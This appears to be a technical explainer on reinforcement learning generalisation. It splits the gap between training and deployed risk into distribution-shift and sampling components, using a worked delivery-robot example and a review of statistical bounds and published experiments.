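# Splitting generalisation error in reinforcement learning into distribution shift and sampling error

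## What an agent is trained on and what it meets in use

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers and language models this way. Most training takes place somewhere cheap and safe, such as a simulator. A trained agent usually does worse in use than its training scores suggest.

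That shortfall has two causes. First, the environment in use may differ from the one in training. Second, training covers only a finite number of attempts in a finite number of places, so part of what the agent learns reflects chance features of that sample.

### A delivery robot

Suppose the makers of a wheeled robot that carries parcels through office buildings train it in simulated buildings before using it in real ones. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained a similar small wheeled robot in simulation to reach goal points without hitting anything. Its main sensor is a lidar, which uses a laser to measure distances all around the robot. The study's settings provide numerical examples for the terms below.

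The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the location of the walls and the parcel's destination. The robot seldom has access to all of it and works from an *observation*, which in these experiments consists of 1,200 laser distances over a 270-degree arc, the direction and distance of the goal, the robot's velocity and its last command. An *action* is one command to the wheels that sets a forward speed of up to 3 metres per second, a sideways speed and a rate of turn. The robot issues a new command ten times a second. The *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. These probabilities depend partly on friction, since a braking command that stops the robot on carpet may let it slide on a wet floor. The *initial-state distribution* gives the probability of each starting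 situation, such as the robot's position and orientation when it sets off.

After every step, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Jestel and colleagues add up five terms: one for progress towards the goal, a small penalty when the nearest obstacle gets too close, a bonus inside the goal area, a penalty for jerky commands, and a final term that is positive for arrival, negative for a collision and zero if time runs out. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state or observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

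One attempt at a delivery, from the start to arrival, collision or time-out, is an *episode*. Its length in steps is the *horizon*, H. Jestel and colleagues cap episodes at 512 steps of a tenth of a second, or about 51 seconds. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$$

Many algorithms discount this sum during training by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The robot experiments use γ = 0.99, so a reward ten seconds ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, point out that researchers commonly drop the discount when they measure actual performance, so the training objective and the reported score can differ slightly even in an unchanged environment.

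The *value function* is the return that a policy can expect from a given state onwards. In the notation of Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the value of state s at step h is

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_h + r_{h+1} + \dots + r_H \mid s_h = s \,\right]$$

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance. A dead-end corridor that points at the goal shows why both are necessary. Each step down the corridor earns a progress reward because the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks, but the value of being there is low because the robot must come all the way back. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards from the agent's initial state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a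 general overview of the field, writes this expected sum as the value of that state.

### Levels and where they come from

A robot that trains in one building can do well by memorising it, so developers train agents on many instances of an environment. Each instance is called a *level*, a term from video games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple games. A program generates every level from a random seed, including its layout, its graphics, and where and when enemies appear. The supply of seeds is practically endless, so a researcher can train an agent on a few hundred levels and test it on others from the same program.

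The idea also applies outside games. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call whatever determines the level the "context", which may be a seed, an identifier or a list of physical parameters. The context stays constant within an episode but may change between episodes. It can affect the transition rule, the starting states, the reward and what the agent observes. For the delivery robot, the context would include the floor plan, the friction of the floor and the weight of the day's parcel.

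Levels come from a distribution, which assigns each one a probability. In the robot experiments, a distribution is a map generator together with its settings. One generator scatters obstacles over open ground, one builds mazes, one joins random points into a network of irregular passages, and one assembles tiles into warehouses, caverns and similar layouts. All of them draw the map's side length from a range of 10 to 20 metres and vary the width of the gaps. The *training distribution* supplies the levels for training, and *held-out levels* are drawn from the same distribution but not used in training.

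Irpan and Song observe that researchers have some choice over what counts as a separate level and what counts as chance within one. Suppose a cleaning trolley stands in a different place each morning. A developer can treat its position as noise within one building, or treat each position as a separate level. If a robot copes only with the trolley positions it met in training, it has overfitted to a single building under the first definition and failed to generalise across levels under the second. Both descriptions are legitimate, so a figure for generalisation means little unless its author says what counted as a level.

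The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of environments that the agent meets in use. It may match the training distribution, though for robots it rarely does. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) list things that can change: the mass of the robot or of the object it handles, friction, the camera, wear in a motor, the starting position, and the amount of noise in sensors and motors. They add that nobody can model the unconstrained real world exactly, so a policy trained in a simulator will always face some mismatch. Qian and colleagues express such changes by giving deployment its own transition rule and initial-state distribution.

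### Risk

To compare performance across these settings it helps to count failure instead of success. A *loss* assigns each episode a number that is higher for worse outcomes. Where a study reports return, the loss can be the best attainable return minus the return achieved. Where it reports success rates, the loss is 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a successful one. The *risk* of a policy π under a distribution P is its expected loss when P supplies the levels:

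$$R_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{level} \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{episode} \sim (\pi,\,\text{level})}\left[\,\text{loss}\,\right]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the failure rate.

*Deployed risk* is the risk under the deployment distribution, which a developer cares about but cannot observe before release. The developer can observe the *empirical training risk*, the average loss over the training episodes and levels. The *generalisation gap* is a policy's deployed risk minus its empirical training risk. Kirk and colleagues define the gap as training return minus test return, because higher return is better. Under both definitions, a positive gap means that the policy did better in training.

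A small gap doesn't show that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that moves at random has a gap close to zero because it fails about equally everywhere, and Cobbe and colleagues saw small gaps in some of their games only because the agents did badly on both training and test levels. The robot experiments include a milder case, in which the policy trained only on mazes succeeded on 75.1% of fresh mazes. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the failures, since the simulator generated new maps every million steps. Most of the failures were time-outs, and when Jestel and colleagues trained a policy on all four map types and also gave it directions from a route planner, it solved 98.8% of mazes. The maze policy mainly lacked a way to plan around dead ends, so its risk would have been high with any number of training mazes.

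### The comparison with supervised learning

In *supervised learning*, the setting of most textbook theory, a model learns from examples to predict a label y from an input x. Suppose the delivery firm also trains a model to read address labels, using 10,000 photographs from one depot. The model will probably do somewhat worse on new photographs from that depot than on the original 10,000, because it has fitted some of their peculiarities. Irpan and Song call this *out-of-sample error*, the difference between the average loss on n examples and the expected loss under the distribution that produced them. If the firm then installs the model at a depot with different printers, accuracy may fall again because of *out-of-distribution error*, the difference in performance between one distribution and another. Training on more photographs from the first depot reduces out-of-sample error but may not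 reduce out-of-distribution error.

In reinforcement learning, n levels take the place of the n photographs. Irpan and Song compare a policy's average reward on the sampled levels with its average reward over the whole distribution of levels, which is the counterpart of out-of-sample error. A change of distribution between training and use corresponds to a new depot.

The analogy with supervised learning fails in one respect, which causes much of the subject's difficulty. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that in supervised learning the data distribution stays fixed while the loss changes as the developer tries different models, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed while the data distribution changes with the policy. A label reader that misreads one photograph doesn't affect which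 photograph comes next, but when a robot turns left at a junction, everything it observes for the rest of the episode depends on that turn.

The steps within an episode are not independent pieces of evidence. A hundred full-length episodes in one simulated building yield 51,200 observations, but only a hundred attempts and a sample of one building. The effects of small changes in the environment can also grow, because a robot that slides half a metre on a wet floor continues from a state it would not otherwise have reached. The policy also keeps changing during training, so early episodes record the behaviour of a policy that no longer exists. Researchers call such outdated data *off-policy*. *Policy drift* is a convenient shorthand, though not a standard term, for the underlying change in the states that the policy visits. Wang and colleagues remark that even setting aside a test set in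 the usual way is awkward, because the episodes keep coming from an updated policy.

For a long time, many researchers reported scores from the training environment and set nothing aside for testing. Zhao and colleagues compared algorithms on simulated robot control and found that choosing an algorithm by its training return led to the wrong choice if the aim was good performance under new conditions.

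### More environments or different ones

A developer who finds a gap will naturally consider collecting either more training environments of the same sort or environments of a different sort. The size of the gap doesn't help the developer choose between these options, which cost different amounts, and either can be a complete waste of money.

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same generator, so any gap in performance between them is due to sampling error, and training on more levels from that generator is the right way to reduce it. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

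Jestel and colleagues trained a robot navigation policy only on open maps with scattered obstacles. It reached the goal on 99.5% of new maps of that type but on only 3.3% of mazes, where it mostly drove straight at the goal and into a wall. More open maps could have raised its success rate on open maps by half a percentage point at most, and there is little reason to think they would have taught it about corridors. Training on all four map types for the same number of steps gave 99.1% on open maps and 76.7% on mazes. On a physical robot in a maze-like arena, the open-map policy again hit the dividing wall. The mixed policy avoided the wall but drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. These were single illustrative runs, so they are weak evidence about success rates.

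Both examples are unusually clean. Studies of robots that search for objects in homes look more like the decision a developer faces. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (Khanna, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared agents trained on 122 virtual houses, mostly re-creations of real ones, with agents trained on 10,000 computer-generated houses. In scans of real homes, agents trained on the 122 houses found the object 19.2% of the time, and those trained on the 10,000 found it 12.5% of the time. The 122 houses were also much larger on average and held far more objects, so the result does not isolate the effect of realism, but it shows that having about eighty times as many houses did not make up for the differences between the two sets.

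*SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) varied both the number and the source of training houses. It trained a search policy on 40, 80 or 120 houses from four sources and tested it in 36 scanned homes not used in training. An untrained policy succeeded 29.7% of the time.

| Source of the training houses | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of real homes | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
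| Generated rooms, furniture in random positions | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Generated rooms, layout by a text model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Generated rooms, layout from an image model | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Tripling the number of houses changed success by less than a point in every row, while the best and worst sources at 120 houses differed by 2.8 points. With three training runs per figure and 1,000 test episodes, a one-point difference deserves little weight.

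The policy trained on the real scans (first row) was one of the weaker ones, even though the scans belong to the same collection as the test homes and so should be the closest of the four sources to the deployment distribution. Liu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their generated houses, 92% of training episodes ended because the policy itself declared the search finished, compared with 75% in the scans, so the policy trained there had more complete searches to learn from. If that is right, changing the training environments affects both how much training differs from use and how well the agent learns in the first place. Comparing two policies by their success in deployment mixes these effects, whereas the generalisation gap and its two parts describe a single policy after training.

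## The decomposition and a worked example

One step of algebra splits the generalisation gap. Let P be the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution and π the policy that training produced. The step is to subtract from the gap, and then add back, the policy's risk under P, which covers the whole training distribution, including all the levels that training never sampled:

$$\underbrace{R_Q(\pi) - \hat{R}(\pi)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} = \underbrace{\left[R_Q(\pi) - R_P(\pi)\right]}_{\text{shift component}} + \underbrace{\left[R_P(\pi) - \hat{R}(\pi)\right]}_{\text{sampling component}}$$

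The hat marks an average over the training sample. The equation holds exactly for any agent, environment or learning algorithm.

The decomposition would hold with any number in the middle, but the risk under P is useful because only one thing then changes within each bracket. The shift component compares two distributions and involves no finite sample. The sampling component compares a finite sample with the distribution that produced it, and it stays the same wherever the policy is later used.

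All three risks must refer to the same policy and the same loss. A training log doesn't quite meet this condition, because most of its episodes come from earlier versions of the policy. A developer can measure the final policy's training risk by freezing the policy and running it again on the training levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) did this with CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, averaging the final agent's performance over 10,000 episodes for each score, on both training levels and new ones.

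### A robot in easy and hard buildings

Suppose the delivery robot meets two kinds of building, easy ones with wide corridors and hard ones with narrow passages and dead ends. The numbers here are invented. After training, the robot fails on 5% of deliveries in new easy buildings and 50% in new hard ones. Hard buildings make up 10% of those produced by the generator that supplied the training buildings, and 40% of those where customers use the robot. The measured failure rate on the training buildings is 4%.

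The two risks are weighted averages:

$$R_P = 0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 9.5\%$$

$$R_Q = 0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 23\%$$

The gap is 23 − 4 = 19 percentage points. The shift component accounts for 23 − 9.5 = 13.5 of them and the sampling component for 9.5 − 4 = 5.5.

The sampling component could arise because the robot has partly memorised its training buildings, or because those buildings are an unrepresentative sample, for instance one with fewer hard buildings than the generator produces on average. In such a sample, failure rates of 2% on deliveries in the easy buildings and 22% in the hard ones would average to the measured 4%.

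In this example, the shift component equals the change in the share of hard buildings multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates, or 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points. It is therefore zero for a policy that fails equally often on both kinds of building. It is also zero when the mix stays the same, even if the policy fails much more often on one kind.

Now suppose the first customers all have easy buildings. The policy and its training are the same as before, so the sampling component is still 5.5 points. The deployed risk is only 5%, which makes the shift component 5 − 9.5 = −4.5 points.

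| | 40% of buildings hard in use | All buildings easy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Measured training failure | 4% | 4% |
| Risk under the training distribution | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Risk under the deployment distribution | 23% | 5% |
| Shift component | +13.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Sampling component | +5.5 points | +5.5 points |
| Generalisation gap | 19 points | 1 point |

The robot has overfitted, but failures rise only from 4% to 5% because its customers happen to have easier buildings than the ones it trained for. A developer who saw only that small rise would probably conclude that training had gone well. The first customer with a hard building will see half of their deliveries fail.

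### Signs and absolute values

Much of the theoretical literature drops the signs. Wang and colleagues define the gap as the absolute difference between the average return over the training episodes and the expected return in the test environment. They insert the expected return in the training environment and apply the triangle inequality, by which the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

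$$\left|\text{gap}\right| \le \left|\text{shift component}\right| + \left|\text{sampling component}\right|$$

Switching from risk to return makes no difference here, since it only reverses the signs. Dropping the components' signs matters more. When both components are positive, as with the 40% mix, the two sides are equal. In the all-easy case, where the components have opposite signs, the right-hand side is 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 points, ten times the actual gap.

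This weaker statement is useful in theoretical work because each component can be bounded separately and the bounds added, without knowing the sign of either component. But a bound on an absolute gap covers improvements as well as failures. Qian and colleagues also use an absolute gap, and in their experiments the training environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones while the deployment environment did not. Removing the random actions may well make a task easier, so a large gap in such a test does not necessarily mean that the agent did worse in deployment.

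Repeating the insertion can give more than two parts. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for agents that act on images. Its proof first inserts an expectation over episodes from the test environment, scored with the return function from training. The final bound has five terms. Two shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training episodes. The other three do not contain n, so more episodes of the same kind cannot reduce them.

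### Too few levels and too few episodes

A training sample is finite in two ways. The robot has visited only some of the buildings the generator can produce, and in each one it has encountered only some of the trolleys, closed doors and wheel slips that could occur by chance. These two limits have different remedies, so splitting the sampling component again is useful.

Take one training level and imagine running the frozen policy on it for an unlimited number of episodes. The resulting average loss is the policy's exact risk on that level. Call the average of these exact risks over all m training levels the *training-level risk*:

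$$\bar{R}_m(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{\text{level } i}(\pi)$$

Inserting it into the sampling component gives

$$R_P(\pi) - \hat{R}(\pi) = \underbrace{\left[R_P(\pi) - \bar{R}_m(\pi)\right]}_{\text{too few levels}} + \underbrace{\left[\bar{R}_m(\pi) - \hat{R}(\pi)\right]}_{\text{too few episodes per level}}$$

Suppose the robot trained in 200 buildings, and its failure rate over unlimited deliveries in those buildings would be 6%, not the measured 4%. Then 3.5 of the 5.5 points come from having too few buildings and 2 from having too few deliveries in each. The whole 19-point gap is the sum 13.5 + 3.5 + 2. More test deliveries in the same 200 buildings would correct the 2 points but would not change the 3.5.

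Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this split for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. A prompt corresponds to a level and one generated answer to an episode. They keep the signs of the errors because they want to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new prompts, and an error in the favourable direction does not undermine that guarantee.

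They also point out that the training set fixes the number of prompts, m, whereas a developer evaluating the finished model can generate as many answers per prompt as the budget allows. With n answers to each prompt, their bound on the prompt term shrinks as 1/√m and their bound on the answer term as 1/√(mn). Generating more answers can therefore make the answer term negligible, but it doesn't reduce the bound on the prompt term.

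The same reasoning applies to a robot whose policy is frozen. If its makers run new episodes in the training buildings, the error from running too few episodes is due to chance and averages out to zero. The error from training in too few buildings does not average out, because training has adapted the policy to those buildings.

### The unit of sampling in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of a level generated from a random seed. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on other levels from the same generator. They interpret the difference in scores as overfitting, which makes it sampling error. Irpan and Song's definitions also make it sampling error, since training and test levels share one distribution. Wang and colleagues, however, class the experiment as "mostly external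 error", where external error means the effect of a changed environment. They do so because training and testing use different numbers of levels, even though the level parameters come from the same distribution.

The two sides use different units of sampling. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, the unit is the episode, and the training distribution is whatever process supplies the episodes. An agent that trains on 500 fixed levels draws every training episode from those levels, while its test episodes come from a generator with about four billion seeds. Because these distributions differ, the difference in risk between them counts as shift, and a million more episodes on the same 500 levels would not reduce it. If the unit is instead the level, the generator is the training distribution and the 500 levels are a sample from it. The difference in risk is then sampling error, and training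 on more levels should reduce it.

In the three-part version, the two readings differ in where they put the error from too few training levels. The training-level risk is the risk under a random choice among the training levels. Counting episodes splits the generalisation error at this risk, which groups the error from too few levels with the shift. Counting levels splits it at the risk under the whole training distribution, which groups that error with the sampling error. For the robot with the 40% mix, counting episodes gives 17 points of external error and 2 of intrinsic error, and counting levels gives 13.5 points of shift and 5.5 of sampling error.

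Either choice is consistent with the arithmetic, but a category that merges the two errors gives a developer little help in deciding what to collect. More buildings from the same generator address the 3.5 points and may do nothing about the 13.5. The episode-based classification is also hard to apply consistently. Zhang and colleagues divided randomly drawn starting states into a training set and a test set, and Wang and colleagues place that experiment under intrinsic error. But a level's seed can count as part of the starting state, so it is unclear why a finite set of starting states should produce one kind of error and a finite set of levels the other.

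The disagreement disappears when every episode takes place on a new level. One group of CoinRun agents trained this way, each on roughly two million different levels. For these agents, sampling an episode is the same as sampling a level, so any gap on new levels from the generator is sampling error on either reading.

### Names in the literature

The two papers that use the term "extrinsic", both from 2026, give it incompatible meanings. The table matches each source's terms to the three parts of the gap.

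| Source | Shift component | Sampling component: too few levels | Sampling component: too few episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and Song | out-of-distribution error | out-of-sample error | no separate term |
| Wang and colleagues | external error | external error | intrinsic error |
| Qian and colleagues | extrinsic gap | no separate term | intrinsic gap |
| Zhu and colleagues | absent from the main result | extrinsic error | intrinsic error |

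Qian and colleagues attribute the extrinsic gap to a difference between the training and deployment environments, whereas Zhu and colleagues attribute the extrinsic error to having a finite set of prompts. The main bound in Zhu and colleagues' paper holds only if the prompts in use come from the training distribution, so a reader who applied Qian and colleagues' meaning would wrongly conclude that the bound allows for a change in deployment. Zhu and colleagues' usage is close to that of Wang and colleagues, who would also treat unsampled levels as outside the training environment.

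"Intrinsic" is more consistent, though not entirely so. Qian and colleagues compute their training average from the states that successive policies visited during training, so their intrinsic gap includes policy drift as well as finite-sample error. The identity at the start of this section has no policy-drift term because it uses the final policy throughout.

### Changing the training changes both components

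Different training produces a different policy, with new values for all three risks, so a developer cannot treat the components as independent and reduce them one at a time.

Suppose the robot's makers raise the share of hard buildings in training from 10% to 40% to match their customers' buildings. The shift component falls to zero by definition, but this alone does not make the robot fail less often in use. The old policy would still fail 23% of the time there, the same rate as under the new training distribution. Any improvement has to come from what the robot learns in the additional hard buildings.

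Suppose the retrained robot fails on 6% of deliveries in its training buildings, 7% in new easy buildings and 25% in new hard ones. Its deployed risk is 0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 25% = 14.2%. The sampling component is 14.2 − 6 = 8.2 points, up from 5.5, perhaps because a hard building has more detail to memorise. Retraining has removed 13.5 points of shift, but the sampling component has grown by 2.7 points and training failure by 2. Deployed failure has therefore fallen by 8.8 points, less than the 13.5 the makers might have expected from the original split.

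Side effects can also be favourable. Adding levels of the same kind is the standard remedy for sampling error, but in CoinRun-Platforms it mainly made the agent more capable. This is a harder variant of CoinRun in which the agent has to find several coins. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced 1,600 training levels with an unlimited supply, the average test score rose from 8.9 to 15.9. The gap between training and test scores had been only about 1.5, so most of the improvement came from better play on training levels as well, where the score rose from 10.4 to 16.0. Cobbe and colleagues credit the generator's mix of levels, which works as an unplanned curriculum.

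### A small gap and a low risk

Rearranging the identity shows what the gap leaves out:

$$R_Q(\pi) = \hat{R}(\pi) + \text{shift component} + \text{sampling component}$$

The first term explains why a policy that moves at random can have almost no gap and still fail. It can also make the agent with the larger gap perform better on new levels. In CoinRun, a small network that trained on a new level in every episode solved 90.9% of levels in training and 90.0% in testing. A larger network that trained on only 4,000 levels solved 97.7% in training and 95.9% in testing. The larger network had about twice the gap but failed less than half as often on new levels.

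Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap could still matter when choosing an algorithm. If one algorithm has a better test score but a much larger gap than its rival, a developer might prefer the rival in a new setting because its performance is less likely to stray from its training score. This is reasonable if the gap is a stable property of the algorithm. The sampling component is arguably stable as long as the training distribution and the number of levels stay the same, but the shift component depends as much on where the policy is deployed as on the algorithm. The robot in the worked example had a gap of 1 point with one set of customers and 19 with another, so a small gap in the first setting would not have guaranteed a small gap in the second.

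## The sampling component: too few episodes and too few environments

The delivery robot's sampling component was 5.5 points, with 3.5 from too few buildings and 2 from too few deliveries in each. Statistical theory gives bounds on how large such errors are likely to be. These bounds are easiest to derive for episodes, and most of them also apply to levels.

### A policy fixed in advance

Suppose the robot's makers take a finished policy from another firm and run it for n independent episodes. If every return lies within a range of width c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average return differs from the policy's expected return by no more than

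$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Wang and colleagues start from this formula, a *concentration bound*, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If each delivery scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, then c = 1. With n = 100 deliveries and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.136. If the policy succeeds in 80 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 66% to 94%.

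Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Measuring the success rate to within one percentage point would take about 18,400 episodes. The formula depends on the policy only through the range of its returns, so a network with a billion weights needs no more test episodes than a hand-written rule.

### Choosing a policy on the same episodes

The formula fails when a developer uses the same episodes to choose a policy and to measure it. If a million policies each succeed on exactly half of all deliveries, and each makes 100 independent trial deliveries, there is about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds 73 times or more. A developer who picks the best performer will then expect a success rate of at least 73% and get 50%. The bound of 0.136 is correct for each policy taken alone, but not for the best performer out of a million. Training is a search of this sort, and it returns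 a policy that happened to do well on the training episodes.

The *union bound* repairs the formula for a finite number of policies, K. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each policy has at most a δ/K chance of a misleading average, the chance that any of the K averages misleads is therefore at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/K gives a bound that holds for all K policies at once, including whichever one training selects:

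$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million policies and 100 episodes, the bound is about 0.296. That is little more than double the 0.136 for a single policy, because the number of policies, K, appears only inside a logarithm. Running 475 episodes would bring the bound for a million policies back to 0.136.

For neural networks, even the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings is large. A small network with 65,600 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 2.1 million possible settings. The union bound then needs nearly 730,000 episodes to fall below 1, the full range of the returns, and is vacuous with fewer.

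### How well a class of policies can fit noise

Counting policies is crude because it charges for two networks that behave identically as if they were different. *Rademacher complexity* measures what the policies can do on the sample. Assume for the moment that every policy in the class can face the same n sets of circumstances, and write G_i(π) for the return of policy π in the i-th. Toss a fair coin to give each episode a sign σ_i, either +1 or −1. Then look for the policy that best matches the signs, with high returns on the plus episodes and low returns on the minus ones. The complexity is the quality of the best match, averaged over coin tosses and samples:

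$$\text{Rad} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,G_i(\pi)\right]$$

A class containing one policy scores 0, since the signs cancel on average. A class that can succeed on any subset of episodes and fail on the rest scores 1/2 if returns are 0 or 1. With high probability, the gap for every policy in the class is at most about twice the complexity plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. For the fully flexible class, twice the complexity is already 1, the largest gap possible, so the bound is vacuous.

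*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment similar to the coin tosses. Agents collected objects in small mazes, for at most 2.1 points per episode. In an altered set of training mazes, a coin toss decided whether each object's reward changed sign, and the result was fixed for that maze. Nothing about these rewards carries over to a new maze, so an agent can score well on the altered mazes only by memorising them. Agents with a convolutional network scored 2.1 when trained on 10 or 100 altered mazes, 2.0 on 1,000, and still 1.2 on 10,000. Their average score on new mazes was below zero for every training set size.

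The same kind of network, trained on 1,000 mazes with ordinary rewards, scored 2.0 on new ones. A bound based only on what the network can fit must also hold for the agent that memorised, so it cannot be tight for the agent that learned the task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds must measure the complexity of the trained model rather than that of all the models the network could have learned.

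### Charging for distance from a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds take that approach ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing any episodes, the developer fixes a *prior*, ρ₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. After training, a second distribution, ρ, takes the place of the single learned policy. A common choice is the learned weights plus random noise. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

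$$\text{expected return of } \rho \;\ge\; \text{average training return of } \rho \;-\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\log\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}{n-1}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the two probability densities over policies drawn from ρ. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged, and it grows as ρ moves away from the prior or becomes more concentrated. For returns between 0 and 1, with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.10 at a divergence of 0, 0.30 at 100 and 0.90 at 1,000.

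The developer has to choose how much noise to add. With little noise, ρ keeps the high training return of the learned policy, but the divergence is large. More noise reduces the divergence but may make the policy worse. If the prior and ρ are both normal distributions with the same spread, and training moves each of 65,600 weights by one standard deviation, the divergence is 32,800 and the bound is vacuous. The method therefore works best when the policy tolerates a lot of noise, or when the prior was already close to a good policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes from work on bandits (single-step decision problems) that these bounds help most when the class of policies is large but the good ones lie close together.

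According to the survey, reinforcement learning usually violates two assumptions of the basic inequality, bounded losses and independent data. Steps within an episode depend on each other even when whole episodes are independent. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that allows for dependent steps through the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the current state hardly depends on where the agent started. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds on several continuous control tasks for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that learns from off-policy data. Mixing does not make up for a shortage of levels, even if the robot drives around the same building for a long time.

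### Drawing the randomness first

The definition of Rademacher complexity assumes that every policy can face the same circumstances. This holds for a label reader, because any version of it can read the same photograph. But a robot's observations depend on its own actions, so an episode recorded with one version can't be reused as what another version would have observed.

Wang and colleagues get around this with the *reparameterisation trick*, which changes the order of events:

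1. Before the episode begins, draw all the random numbers it will need, ξ₀, ξ₁, …, ξ_T, from a distribution that does not depend on the policy.
2. Compute the starting state from the first of them, s₀ = I(ξ₀), where I is a fixed function.
3. At each step, compute the next state as s_{t+1} = T(s_t, π(s_t), ξ_t), where the transition function T is also fixed and contains no chance of its own.
4. Add up the rewards.

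Suppose a robot braking on a wet floor slides with probability 20% if it brakes hard and 5% if it brakes gently. We can draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 in advance and let the robot slide whenever the number is below the probability for its chosen action. If the number is 0.15, the robot will slide under a policy that brakes hard but not under one that brakes gently. Both outcomes are determined once the number is drawn, but each policy still faces the correct odds over many draws. When there are finitely many states, we can get the same effect by adding a suitable random number to the logarithm of each state's probability and picking the state with the largest total.

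An episode is now a deterministic function of the noise and the policy. The noise has the same distribution under every policy, so draws of noise can replace the photographs as the sample, and the return can replace the loss. The bounds from supervised learning then apply to the policy with the highest average return on n fixed draws of noise.

They still require some control over the Rademacher complexity. Wang and colleagues obtain it by assuming that the environment, the reward and the policy are all smooth, in the sense that a small change of input causes at most a proportionate change of output. Their bound on the complexity is of order

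$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

where m is the number of policy parameters, here assumed to be bounded in size, and β limits how fast the return can change as the parameters change. The horizon enters through β. A small difference between two states can grow by a factor of up to ν at each step, partly because the environment carries it forward and partly because the policy reacts to it with a different action. If ν is 1.1, the factor after 128 steps is about 200,000. If ν is below 1, differences die out.

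The smoothness assumption excludes environments with discrete states, where a tiny change in probability can switch the next state. Wang and colleagues note that the PAC-Bayes bound still applies there. They concede that a bound proportional to √m does not explain why networks with far more parameters than training episodes often generalise well.

### Testing the bound in a simulation

To test whether real gaps vary with the quantities in the bound, Wang and colleagues built an artificial environment in which the next state is a random linear function of the current state, the action and some noise. They gave the optimiser full access to this function, so training resembled supervised learning. They trained each policy on 128 episodes of 128 steps and then tested it on 128 new episodes. The gaps below are in units of return, averaged over 100 trials for each network size.

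| Policy parameters | 65,600 | 131,300 | 263,200 | 583,400 | 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.204 | 0.183 | 0.214 | 0.336 | 0.418 |

The gap dipped at first as network size increased, but at the largest size it was roughly double its value at the smallest. Over the same range √m grows about fourfold, so the bound and the gap both increase overall, but the bound increases faster.

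A second experiment varied the policy's smoothness by changing its *temperature*, the number by which the final layer divides its scores before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the policy's output change less when the state changes.

| Temperature | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.554 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.468 | 0.471 |

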